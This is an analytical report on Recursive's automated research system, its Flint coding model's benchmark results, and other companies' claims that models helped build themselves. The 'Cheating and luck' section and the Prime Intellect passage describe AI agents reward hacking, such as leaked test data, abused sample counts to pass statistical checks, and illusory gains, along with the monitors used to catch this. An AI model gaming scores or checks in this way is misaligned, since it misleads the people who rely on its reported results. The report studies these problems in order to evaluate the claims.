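1. The system proposes an idea, such as keeping the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) high for longer.
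2. It implements the idea by editing the training program.
3. It runs the experiment, and the training finishes in 79.5 seconds.
4. It validates the result. Chance could account for half a second, so it repeats the run several times. It also checks that the new program still does the whole task.
5. It uses the result to choose the next experiment. If the gain was real, it might keep the learning rate high for even longer.

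The system runs many of these research threads in parallel. It keeps useful information from earlier experiments and combines promising threads, which takes further experiments because gains don't always add up. If one thread saves half a second with a better learning rate and another saves half a second with a different optimizer, the two changes together may save a full second or interfere with each other and save nothing.

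Recursive has not disclosed which language models the system uses, and its post refers only to "the underlying models". Since Flint was the company's first model, the June system probably ran on models from other developers.

### The three results

| Benchmark | Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train a small model as well as possible in five minutes on one chip | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
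| NanoGPT speedrun | Train a small model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips | Seconds | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Write fast kernels for 235 tasks | Average score (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

NanoChat Autoresearch is the five-minute task from Karpathy's autoresearch. Its score, bits per byte, is the number of bits needed to store each byte of new text when a program compresses it using the model's predictions. Better predictions make the compressed file smaller. At the previous best score, a megabyte of text would shrink to about 117 kilobytes, and at Recursive's score to about 114. The gain is more noticeable in training time. Recursive's solution reached the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result about 1.3 times as fast as the previous best solution.

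That previous best came from autoresearch@home, a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked together on the task. Socher said that Recursive's system needed a little more than a day or two. Both efforts started from Karpathy's program, which was already well tuned, so Recursive also tried a much cruder starting point. The system improved that version from 1.059 to 0.9344, just ahead of the community's best. The company cautioned that this doesn't prove the system rediscovered the techniques by itself, because the underlying models may already have known many of them.

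Socher said the system had found "truly interesting novel ideas" and had not merely tuned settings. The main example was a set of tables with learned information about pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens. Looking up a familiar pair in a table takes less time than working out the connection through attention. Humans had already added a similar table for pairs to the NanoGPT speedrun by March, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. The Eureka Machine added triples and fed the information into a different part of the network, which is useful but closer to adapting a known idea than to inventing one.

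The speedrun is a public competition. By METR's count, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds. Recursive reported a further cut from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or 2.8%. In its July announcement, Amazon wrote that the system "beat a two-year human leaderboard record". The competition was two years old, but the record was at most about three months old, because the best time in March was still above 85 seconds. AI agents had also shared credit for four earlier records.

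Recursive described its gain as similar to or larger than recent human contributions. In July, METR (2026) estimated, partly from interviews with two prolific contributors, that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work. METR considers the estimate highly uncertain, but at that rate a strong human competitor could have made the system's 2.8% improvement in about 44 hours, or roughly a working week.

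It is unclear whether the competition's organisers ever accepted the record. Recursive's post gives a time of 77.5 seconds, while its repository of released files gives 77.3, measured on chips from the cloud company Modal, and lists the official timing as pending. Wang (2026), in a social media post on the day of the announcement, gave 77.34. An official timing would be useful because the lead is only about two seconds and the same program can run at slightly different speeds on different machines. METR got a slower time when it reran an earlier record.

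SOL-ExecBench, hosted by Nvidia, tests kernel writing on tasks drawn from real AI workloads. A score of 0.5 matches optimized code in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI, and 1.0 is the estimated limit of the hardware. Recursive averaged 0.754, which closed 18% of the gap between the previous best score and that limit. Entries from the companies doubleAI and Cursor averaged 0.690 and 0.564. Recursive led in all four categories of kernel, though others may have scored higher on individual kernels. According to Socher, the search took a couple of days, and nobody on the team had specialised in writing kernels for Nvidia chips. This suggests that automated search can replace some scarce expertise when software can test the results.

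Recursive open-sourced files from these runs so that others could inspect and build on the system's outputs. Anyone with the right chips can rerun a training program or time a kernel, so the June results are easier to check than the company's account of how it made Flint. But no one can tell from a finished program, or from Flint's weights, how much a person guided the search.

### Cheating and luck

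Any such loop is open to reward hacking. For instance, a training program could score well because some of the test text had leaked into its training data. In an automated search, such a trick can spread because the system builds later experiments on whatever scored best.

Recursive found what it called minor reward hacks in the best autoresearch@home solution and removed them before the comparison. The previous best of 0.9372 is therefore Recursive's measurement of an edited program. Removing the hacks was reasonable, but it meant Recursive decided what counted as cheating in a competitor's work.

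Recursive says its system checks for reward hacks before it treats a better score as progress. The company also chose benchmarks whose scoring it could harden against them. It worked with Nvidia, one of its investors, to look for hacks in the kernels, and Socher said that pretty much all of the kernels checked out.

Even without cheating, the loop can keep useless changes by chance. Training begins with random numbers, so the same program gives a slightly different result each time. If a system tests 200 changes that make no difference, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, about ten will pass. A system that keeps them will appear to make steady progress when it has made none. Recursive guarded against this on NanoChat by averaging over ten runs with different random starting points.

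METR saw agents fall into this trap when it ran six of them on the main speedrun, starting from the March record. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the starting program when METR retested them. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains. Even for the best models, METR thought only about 70% of the contributions met the standards of the competition's maintainer.

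METR also compared the agents' costs with its estimate for people, about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Agents did well on small budgets, but their returns fell off faster than people's. People became the better value at a budget of at most about $3,000, which corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2%. Recursive's 2.8% improvement was larger, but without the cost of its search there is no way to tell whether its system was more efficient than these agents or ran for longer.

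### How other AI agents did on the speedrun

In 2025, researchers used the speedrun's history to test whether agents could reproduce improvements that people had made. By 2026, the question was whether agents could find new ones. In August, Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research, published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It covers 153 runs by 18 models on a variant called the optimizer speedrun.

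In this variant, competitors can change the optimizer and related settings, but not the network's architecture or its data. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target accuracy, however long each step takes. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, considered this variant closer to research than the main speedrun because competitors look for the best method and don't have to make the program run fast.

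Each run used eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The agents had no internet access and were told to keep going without asking for help. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human result, which the competition had not yet accepted, was 2,600 steps. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from random starting points that it could not change. The average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect made the rules this strict because models in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. An AI monitor also audited the runs every hour, but the company switched it off after hundreds of its reports showed no cheating.

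The table lists some of the best results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The last column shows how much of the 690-step gap between the starting program and the human record each model closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
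| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 | 12.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 1.6 | 7.2% |

No model matched the human record. Fable 5 came closest, but its progress slowed. It saved 280 steps on the first day and took nearly eight more days to save another 284. Some of the ranking is noise, since two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the most promising run. The ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 means little. Fable 5 also ran longer than the others, but it and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models on equal budgets.

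The stronger models mostly had similar ideas to the weaker ones but ran their experiments better. Weaker models abandoned an approach after one unlucky run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and went back to failed ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had led to its previous record after a new component made them unnecessary. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

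The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the agents, because human competitors read one another's submissions while the agents had only what they had learned in training. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents that could read the public submissions beat the human record of the time, with Claude Opus 4.7 reaching 2,930 steps against 2,990. The two agents performed about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, sometimes to check on the work and sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Claude repeatedly stopped to wait for instructions, while OpenAI's Codex kept working but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

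When Prime Intellect required every idea in the May experiment to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. The company suspected that reading other people's submissions made agents less inventive, which is partly why it cut off internet access in August. The August runs still produced no fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the speedrun had few big ideas left to find or the models were unable to find them.

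Progress can be fast even without such ideas. METR classified the speedrun's records by the depth of the idea behind them. Those that took little or moderate insight produced a 21-fold speed-up, and the deeper ideas multiplied that by only about 1.5, for a total of 31-fold. An automated system that finds many small improvements could therefore be valuable to a company like Recursive even if it never produces a breakthrough.

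The August results also make it more important to know which models the Eureka Machine uses. Prime Intellect ran Kimi K3 with two sets of control software, and the best results with each were only 44 steps apart. The best and worst models in the table are more than 500 steps apart. This is only one comparison on one task, but it raises the possibility that much of the Eureka Machine's ability comes from its language models. If so, competitors with access to the same models could build something similar, and the system would improve whenever another company released a better model.

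### Why a single score makes automation easier

A speedrun entry trains in less than a minute and a half and produces a result that is easy to compare. Ignoring set-up time, one machine could test about 1,100 programs a day. The loop can therefore try bad ideas without wasting much computing time, since the score quickly shows that they failed. METR lists similar conditions for the problems on which it measures agents, which should have a well-defined measure, steady progress and checks that use few resources. It warns that results on such convenient problems could overstate how useful agents are for AI research in general.

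Deciding what a new model should be like meets few of these conditions. No experiment can settle a tradeoff like Flint's between speed and coding ability, because the right balance depends on what users want. Even when the aim is clear, the evidence can be expensive. METR notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it can measure how a new pretraining method affects a leading model.

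Results on tiny models may also fail to carry over to larger ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out that the speedrun does not capture effects that depend on scale. Some discoveries do transfer. Muon, an optimizer that a human competitor introduced in the speedrun's third record, later helped train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the only way to find out whether a method transfers is to try it on a larger model, which is the kind of slow, expensive experiment that the benchmark avoids.

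Of the Eureka Machine's tasks on Flint, writing kernels is the most like the June tests. SOL-ExecBench includes a category for quantized calculations, in which Recursive averaged 0.809 against 0.771 for the previous best. The benchmark used Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, so it didn't test kernels for Apple laptops, but the job was still to produce the same answers in less time. Success on the benchmark makes it quite believable that the system wrote Flint's kernels itself.

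The quantization recipe and the architecture search are less exact matches, because both also had to preserve Flint's coding ability, which can't be measured as quickly. NanoChat resembles the work on optimizers and training recipes, but it measures text prediction after five minutes of training, whereas Flint had to complete programming tasks after far longer training. None of the June tests involved choosing training data for a coding model.

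The system did not have to choose a goal for any of the June results. People had already decided that faster training and faster kernels were worth having. Clune, one of the company's founders, told Der Spiegel that solutions exist for all the remaining obstacles to recursive self-improvement and only need refinement. The June results offer no evidence for or against that claim when it comes to choosing goals.

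## Do Flint's results show how much the AI contributed?

The June tests scored the Eureka Machine's own output, while Flint's benchmarks score a finished model that people and AI agents made together. The benchmarks show that Flint is strong for its size, but they are much weaker evidence about how much the AI agents contributed to that strength.

### How good Flint is

Recursive tested Flint on six benchmarks, three of which require it to work as an agent. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, a model carries out tasks on a computer's command line, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro v2, it receives a bug report or feature request from a real software project and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. In the other three, the model gives a single answer. LiveCodeBench v6 consists of programming problems, while IFBench and IFEval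 test whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit.

Flint's model card, the technical summary that Recursive published with the weights, gives scores of 54.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89.7% on SWE-Bench Pro v2 and 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Each is an average over at least five attempts, which reduces the effect of luck. Flint had up to five hours per task. It had no internet access on the two SWE benchmarks, so it couldn't look up the fix that the project's programmers had written. It did have access on Terminal-Bench, but Recursive counted any solution Flint found online as a failure. These rules are sensible, but Recursive ran the tests itself and had targeted these benchmarks during development.

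Recursive says Flint leads all mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on agentic coding. 杨 reports that on nearly every test Flint beat models that run on similar hardware, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 and Laguna, from the startup Poolside, and that it had the highest IFBench score of any model compared.

The category excludes dense models. A dense model in Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.8 series reportedly beats Flint on most of the six benchmarks, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 it scores 73.0%, 18 points more than Flint. Recursive's claim that Flint "rivals" dense models of similar size is therefore generous on that test. Flint's advantage is that it scores fairly close to such models while running several times as fast.

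The best coding models are much further ahead. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the company's model scores 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and that the five leading models from other developers score between 88% and 92%. One of them, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 70 times as many as Flint.

Scores from the previous version, Terminal-Bench 2.0, are not a safe comparison. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports how success rates changed when the benchmark's maintainers repaired faulty tasks. The average rate across agents rose from 5% to 80% on one task and fell from 53.3% to 36.7% on another, because the second task's old checker had accepted wrong answers.

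### Why the "harder" test gives the higher score

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In Scale Labs' paper *SWE-Bench Pro*, the best models solved about 23% of the benchmark's public tasks, while most top models at the time solved over 70% of Verified. Flint scored higher on Pro (89.7%) than on Verified (74.2%). The most likely reason is that Flint was tested on a heavily repaired version of Pro.

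OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the original's tasks were broken. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) explains two faults that OpenAI had already found in Verified, either of which can make a model fail after doing everything it was asked to do. A test can be too narrow, rejecting a correct program because, for example, a function doesn't have the name used in the reference solution. It can also be too wide, checking for behaviour that the task description never mentioned.

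The repairs came in September 2026. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 software engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks. The new version drops 89 of the 731 original tasks and repairs 391 of the remaining 642. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports that the revision rewrote parts of many problem statements, tests and execution environments. It also reports that the original reference solution got the same pass-or-fail verdict in 68 of 71 tasks checked in both versions. The repairs therefore probably raised scores by telling models what the tests required and by accepting other correct solutions.

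Strong models now solve nearly all of the repaired tasks. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9% and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, 89.9%. Flint is level with Inkling and less than ten points behind Opus 5. On a test this easy, failure counts are more informative than that gap, which looks remarkably small for a laptop model. Flint fails about 66 of the 642 tasks and Opus 5 about four.

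Flint scored 89.7% on the repaired benchmark, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is first on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the original with 61.5%. The tests differ, so comparing the two scores could easily mislead readers. The original's tasks and testing software are still available for reproducing old results, as *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) notes, but the repaired set has been the default since its release on 22 September.

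SWE-bench Verified has had no such repair. OpenAI stopped using it in February. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests, which lower scores, and contamination, which raises them because models have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Both could affect Flint's score, since the model card for its later version gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, almost two years after Verified came out. Contamination can't explain why Flint's Verified score is the lower of the two, but it is a reason not to take 74.2% as an exact measure of skill.

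### Independent tests

Few people outside Recursive have published tests of Flint. SvelteBench, a public leaderboard of more than 200 models, includes a 4-bit version of Flint. The benchmark's tasks involve writing components in Svelte, a framework for building websites.

Flint scored 92.2%, slightly below a compressed Qwen 3.6 model with 27 billion parameters (93.3%) and Poolside's Laguna XS.2 (95.6%). Most scores on the leaderboard are multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests that each model made 90 attempts. If so, Flint passed 83, Qwen 84 and Laguna 86, while Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, also passed only 84. The test therefore shows that Flint can write competent Svelte code, but it can't show whether Flint or Laguna is the better coding model.

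SvelteBench is more useful as a check on Flint's speed. Flint generated 27.6 tokens per second through Ollama, a general program for running models locally, compared with 9.1 for the dense Qwen model and 3.6 for Google's dense Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters. If all three ran on the same machine, Flint was three times as fast as Qwen and nearly eight times as fast as Gemma. That is broadly consistent with Recursive's claim of a fivefold advantage.

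A user would notice the time per answer more than the tokens per second. Flint took about a minute on average, Qwen nine and a half minutes, and Gemma just under three. Gemma generated tokens more slowly than Flint but made up much of the difference by writing answers about a third as long.

### What changed in Flint 1.1

Recursive published Flint 1.1 in December, about six weeks after the first release. The company kept the same pretrained base and changed the later training, mainly to fix errors in how Flint used software tools. Local Model Watch gives the new scores from the model card.

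| Benchmark | Flint | Flint 1.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 54.9% | 64.5% | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro v2 | 89.7% | 91.5% | +1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.2% | 76.6% | +2.4 |

A coding agent acts by sending commands in a format set by its harness, the control software around the model. In a command to open a file, the file's location might be called "path" in one harness and "file_path" in another. If the model uses the wrong name, the command doesn't run, even if the model's plan for fixing the bug was good.

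Recursive tested this by running Flint 1.1 on 200 tasks in each of six setups. These included the coding tools Claude Code, Cline and Codex, and another harness with its argument names changed. The model solved between 91.0% and 93.5% of the tasks in each setup. Its average was 92.0%, compared with 81.6% for the original Flint. In every setup, at most 0.4% of its tool calls failed to run.

The ten-point gain from this kind of repair suggests that the first Flint had learned some habits that suited particular harnesses. Recursive's launch tests used only two harnesses, one for Terminal-Bench and one for the SWE benchmarks. A research loop that optimizes scores in a couple of harnesses isn't rewarded for preventing errors in others. The weakness may have arisen this way, but a human team working towards the same benchmarks could easily have made the same mistake.

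The new results also show a larger loss from compression than the 0.7 points Recursive reported at the launch. On the six-harness test, simulated 4-bit storage lowered the original Flint's score by 3.4 points, from 81.6% to 78.2%, and Flint 1.1's by only 1.2. The two results for the original Flint don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differ and the simulation may have left out the training stage that recovers lost accuracy. But they show that a compression recipe can barely lower scores on one set of tests and lower them much more on another.

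Flint 1.1 is a better model than Flint, and the scores would have improved by the same amount whether the Eureka Machine or an engineer reading error logs had found the problem.

### From a good model to a large AI contribution

The same difficulty applies to the whole project. A model with Flint's exact weights would get the same benchmark scores whether human engineers or an AI research system had produced it. To infer the AI's contribution from those scores, one needs a reason to think that people could not have done as well without the system.

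A claim about how much the AI system contributed is a claim about what would have happened without it. Recursive's strongest evidence for such a claim is the schedule. A small team at a new company with no earlier model reached the top of its chosen class in under four months. Such teams usually have to build their training software and data from nothing, and many never produce a competitive model. So Flint's success should count as at least some evidence that the AI contributed.

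Flint's success is stronger evidence that the Eureka Machine did much of the work if the same success was unlikely without much help from it. Suppose a team like Recursive's had a 60% chance of succeeding if the system did much of the work, and a 30% chance if it did little. Flint's success would then double the odds that the system did much of the work, so someone who had put the probability at 25% should raise it to 40%. If the chance of success without much help were 50% instead, the same person should raise it only to about 29%.

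That chance was probably not small. Recursive had experienced founders and a lot of money and computing power. Other developers had published the designs of similar models, and Flint may have been trained on a stronger model's output. Any team in 2026 could also use commercial coding agents. The category Flint leads is also narrow, and Recursive could choose which category to advertise after seeing the results.

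The "under four months" figure has the same problem. If the same people would have needed six months with ordinary AI assistants, the Eureka Machine made them 1.5 times as fast. If they would have needed a year, it made them three times as fast, and if they would have needed four months anyway, it saved no time.

### A comparison with Laguna

Another company's project can stand in for the missing counterfactual if the two are similar enough. Laguna XS.2 is a natural comparison because it is also a small coding model with open weights, and Poolside made it without the Eureka Machine. Flint was ahead on nearly all of Recursive's launch tests and three attempts behind on SvelteBench, so the two models probably have roughly similar abilities. People using other methods could evidently build a model about as good as Flint.

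It is harder to tell whether Recursive achieved its results with less effort. The company had fewer than 30 employees in May, but it has not disclosed how many of them worked on Flint or how much computing power the project used. Without those numbers, its effort can't be compared with the effort that went into Laguna, even if the latter were fully known.

The companies' histories also complicate the comparison. Poolside has worked on coding models since 2023 and could reuse software and data from earlier projects, so the time it spent on Laguna XS.2 alone would understate the effort behind it. Recursive started later and could learn from more published work, including Laguna itself. A count of Recursive's time would be incomplete without the time spent building the Eureka Machine.

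Suppose the missing figures showed that Flint took 15 people four months, or 60 person-months, and that a rival took 30 people eight months, or 240 person-months. The Eureka Machine might explain the fourfold difference, but so might better engineers, more computing power or a less ambitious goal. Comparing only two companies wouldn't separate these causes, though a large difference that remained after adjusting for computing power would strengthen Recursive's case.

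### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Even a reliable figure for the AI's share of Flint's development would not show how much the AI sped up the project. Amdahl's law, from computing, describes how the two are related.

Let the project take one unit of time without AI. Let *s* be the share of that time spent on tasks that AI can take over, and let *k* be how many times faster those tasks go with AI. The remaining tasks still take 1 − *s*, and the AI's tasks now take *s*/*k*. The total speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

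speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI takes over 90% of the work and does it ten times as fast, the work takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, a speed-up of about 5.3. Increasing the AI's share alone can't raise the speed-up above ten, because the AI does its tasks only ten times faster. Making the AI faster alone can't either, because people still need a tenth of the original time for their part.

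| Share of work done by AI (*s*) | Speed on that work (*k*) | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 90% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 0.8 times | 0.8 times (slower) |

A system that does half the work very quickly can save as much time as one that does 90% of the work at a moderate speed. In the last row, AI does nearly all the work, but the project takes longer than it would have without AI. That could happen if people had to spend a lot of time correcting the AI's work.

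Such calculations can easily overlook the time people spend checking the AI's results. If checking added a tenth of the original project time to the example with a speed-up of 5.3, the total would be 0.29 of the original time and the speed-up would fall to about 3.4.

The share depends on when it is measured. In the same example without the checking, the AI's tasks take 90% of the time in the old way of working but only 47% (0.09 of 0.19) in the new one. A company could truthfully report either figure. Recursive's phrase "nearly every part" does not measure *s* in either sense, and it does not indicate *k*.

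The formula also assumes that the tasks happen one after another. In a real project, people can work on data while a system tests kernels. Speeding up the kernel work tenfold then saves no calendar time if the data work takes longer. Similarly, if Flint spent six weeks training on a fixed set of chips, writing code faster would not have shortened those weeks, though a more efficient training method might have.

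### What would measure the contribution

An ablation would show how much a particular discovery mattered to the model. Researchers remove one component, or replace it with a standard one, and measure the difference. This is easy for Flint's kernels, because anyone can run the same model with different software. To test the architecture or the training data, Recursive would have to train another version of Flint, perhaps at a smaller scale.

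Ablations have to remove improvements in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose a model scores 60 without two data improvements, 64 with either one and 65 with both. Removing either one from the finished model lowers the score by only one point, but removing both lowers it by five. Adding up the two separate losses would give two points, which understates the system's contribution.

An ablation also can't show whether a person would have found the same improvement. Even if it showed that the 4-bit output layer accounted for a 20% gain in speed, an engineer might have tried the same change early on.

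Time logs could record how long people spent setting goals, writing tests, fixing failed runs and rejecting bad ideas, and how much computing power the agents used. "Built largely by AI" would be a fair description if two people had supervised the system for an hour a day, but misleading if ten engineers had spent most of the four months steering it. The logs still wouldn't show how long the work would have taken without the AI.

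To measure how much the AI contributed, Recursive would need a second team with similar skills, the same budget and ordinary coding assistants, working towards the same goal without the Eureka Machine. Both teams would have to start from the same published knowledge, and the second could not see what the first had discovered. Recursive could then compare how long each team took to reach the same score, or what score each reached by the same deadline. This would come closest to measuring the system's value, but it would be expensive, and a single pair of teams might differ by chance, for example if an unlucky training run set one team back several weeks.

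Smaller experiments would be more practical. Recursive could collect 40 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a kernel or cleaning a data set, and randomly assign each to engineers working with or without the Eureka Machine. With enough tasks, differences in difficulty would tend to average out. This would measure how much the Eureka Machine speeds up individual tasks, but not how much it speeds up choosing which tasks are worth doing.

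METR has made this comparison with ordinary AI tools. In a study published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The tools in that study were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown doesn't show how AI affects developers now. The error in the developers' estimates is more relevant to Flint. Even if everyone at Recursive believed the Eureka Machine had saved months, their belief would be poor evidence without a comparison.

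METR's follow-up study, reported in February 2026, found signs of a speed-up. Developers who had taken part in the first study needed about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but the margin of error for each group included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others did not submit the tasks they most wanted its help with.

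Recursive would probably meet the same resistance if it asked engineers to work without a system they depended on. It could avoid some of this by listing the tasks before assigning them and by paying people to finish the ones they would rather give to the system.

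## How does Flint compare with other models said to have helped build themselves?

Recursive has not published a controlled comparison of that kind for Flint, so the nearest substitute is what other companies have said about their own models. Between February and July 2026, OpenAI, the Chinese company MiniMax, DeepReinforce and Thinking Machines Lab each released a model that it said had helped create, improve or train itself. Most of these claims describe a different arrangement from Recursive's, though they sound similar.

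### Working on itself or building another model

When companies say a model helped build itself, they usually mean that they used an early version of it on its own later training or deployment. Developers regularly save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint from partway through is already a working model, so engineers can use it to look for bugs in the rest of the process.

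Flint's case is different because an earlier AI system, the Eureka Machine, worked on it. Recursive does not say that Flint took any part in its own development. Constantin's headline is easy to misread, because the "its" in "its own AI" refers to the company, not to Flint.

A model can help build itself only once a useful checkpoint exists, and by then people have already settled the architecture and much of the data. A separate system can take part from the start, as the Eureka Machine did when it compared designs for Flint. But when a model works on itself, any improvement also improves the system doing the work. Improving Flint doesn't improve the Eureka Machine unless Recursive uses Flint, or something it learned from making Flint, to do so.

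### Help with a model's own training

OpenAI made the year's best-known claim on 5 February, when *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the coding model the company's first "that was instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns in it and propose fixes. Engineers used it to adapt the harness and to find out why the servers so rarely reused earlier calculations. During the launch, the new model adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.

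In one of OpenAI's examples, a researcher chose the question, and GPT-5.3-Codex chose the method and did the analysis. The researcher wanted to know how much more the model got done in each turn of a conversation than earlier models. The model came up with simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how users reacted and how far the task had advanced. It then ran the rules over all the session logs and wrote a report.

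These are useful jobs, but OpenAI does not say that the model designed its own architecture, chose its training data or invented a training method. It also says that Codex's recent progress builds on research projects that took months or years. OpenAI gives no figure for the model's share of the work or for the time saved, saying only that the new abilities powerfully accelerated its teams. In several of the examples it credits "Codex", the product's name, so earlier models may have done some of the work.

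Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) said that headlines claiming Codex had built itself were overstated. It pointed out that other software companies were already using AI to manage deployments, debug code and handle test results. That is a fair reading of OpenAI's own list of tasks. The new part was that the model did this work on its own training and serving system.

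MiniMax similarly described M2.7 as its first model "deeply participating in its own evolution". The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* compared the claim with OpenAI's. MiniMax gave more detail than OpenAI about how the arrangement works and is one of the few companies to quantify it.

An internal version of M2.7 built a harness for research agents, which MiniMax's reinforcement learning team now uses. A researcher first discusses an idea for an experiment with the agent, which then looks up earlier research, prepares the data and launches the experiment. While it runs, the agent reads the logs, fixes bugs and analyses the results. People step in for discussions and critical decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30–50% of this workflow.

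The company does not say whether that percentage counts hours, steps or something else. If it counts hours, people would still need 50–70% of the original time even if M2.7 did its part instantly, so by Amdahl's law the workflow would be at most 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The figure also covers only one team's workflow, not the whole development of M2.7. "Capable of handling" may describe what the model can do at its best, not what it usually did.

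MiniMax also let M2.7 work without people for more than 100 rounds, trying to improve a model's programming performance. In each round it examined failed attempts, planned and made a change to the harness, ran the tests and decided whether to keep the change. It found better settings for how randomly the model picks its next token, wrote more specific working instructions and added a check for when the agent was stuck in a loop. None of this changed the model's parameters, and MiniMax doesn't say whether the model being improved was M2.7 itself.

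The loop raised performance on MiniMax's internal tests by 30%. If the model had solved 40% of the tasks before, it could have solved 52% or 70% afterwards, depending on whether the 30% is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. It is also unclear whether the final score came from tasks the loop had not already used to choose its changes. Anyone can download M2.7 and measure how well it codes, but the tests and the records of the 100 rounds are internal.

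MiniMax tested M2.7's research skills in a more standard way on 22 machine learning competitions, giving it 24 hours for each of three trials. M2.7 won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, behind Claude Opus 4.6 (75.7%) and GPT-5.4 (71.2%) and level with Gemini 3.1. This supports the claim that M2.7 can run experiments by itself. It is weak evidence of how much M2.7 contributed to its own development, since the two models that did better could presumably have done the same jobs for MiniMax.

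### Models that take part in their own training

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, gave the most literal demonstration of a model changing itself. It released a model called Inkling on 15 July. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) includes a recorded session in which the company asked the model to fine-tune itself (to train its own parameters a little further for a particular purpose).

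People chose the goal, which was a version of Inkling that never uses the letter "e". They picked it because instructions alone can't reliably produce this behaviour. Inkling then did the rest:

1. It drafted a plan.
2. It wrote a test for the behaviour and generated examples to train on.
3. It started the training through Tinker, the company's service for customizing models.
4. It loaded the new parameters into the program it was running in, so that the next answer came from the changed model.

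The screen shows three new files totaling 233 lines of code. The project is small and unusually convenient, since software can spot a forbidden letter instantly. It's harder to check that the answers still make sense, and a model could get a perfect score on the letter test by replying "No" to everything. The demonstration ends with a sample answer from the new model and gives no success rate over many questions.

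Inkling had also finished its main training before the session began, so the session did not contribute to the released model. Learning to avoid the letter "e" presumably didn't make Inkling better at training models either. Thinking Machines Lab presents the demonstration as showing customers what customization involves, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) likewise reported that customization was the company's current focus.

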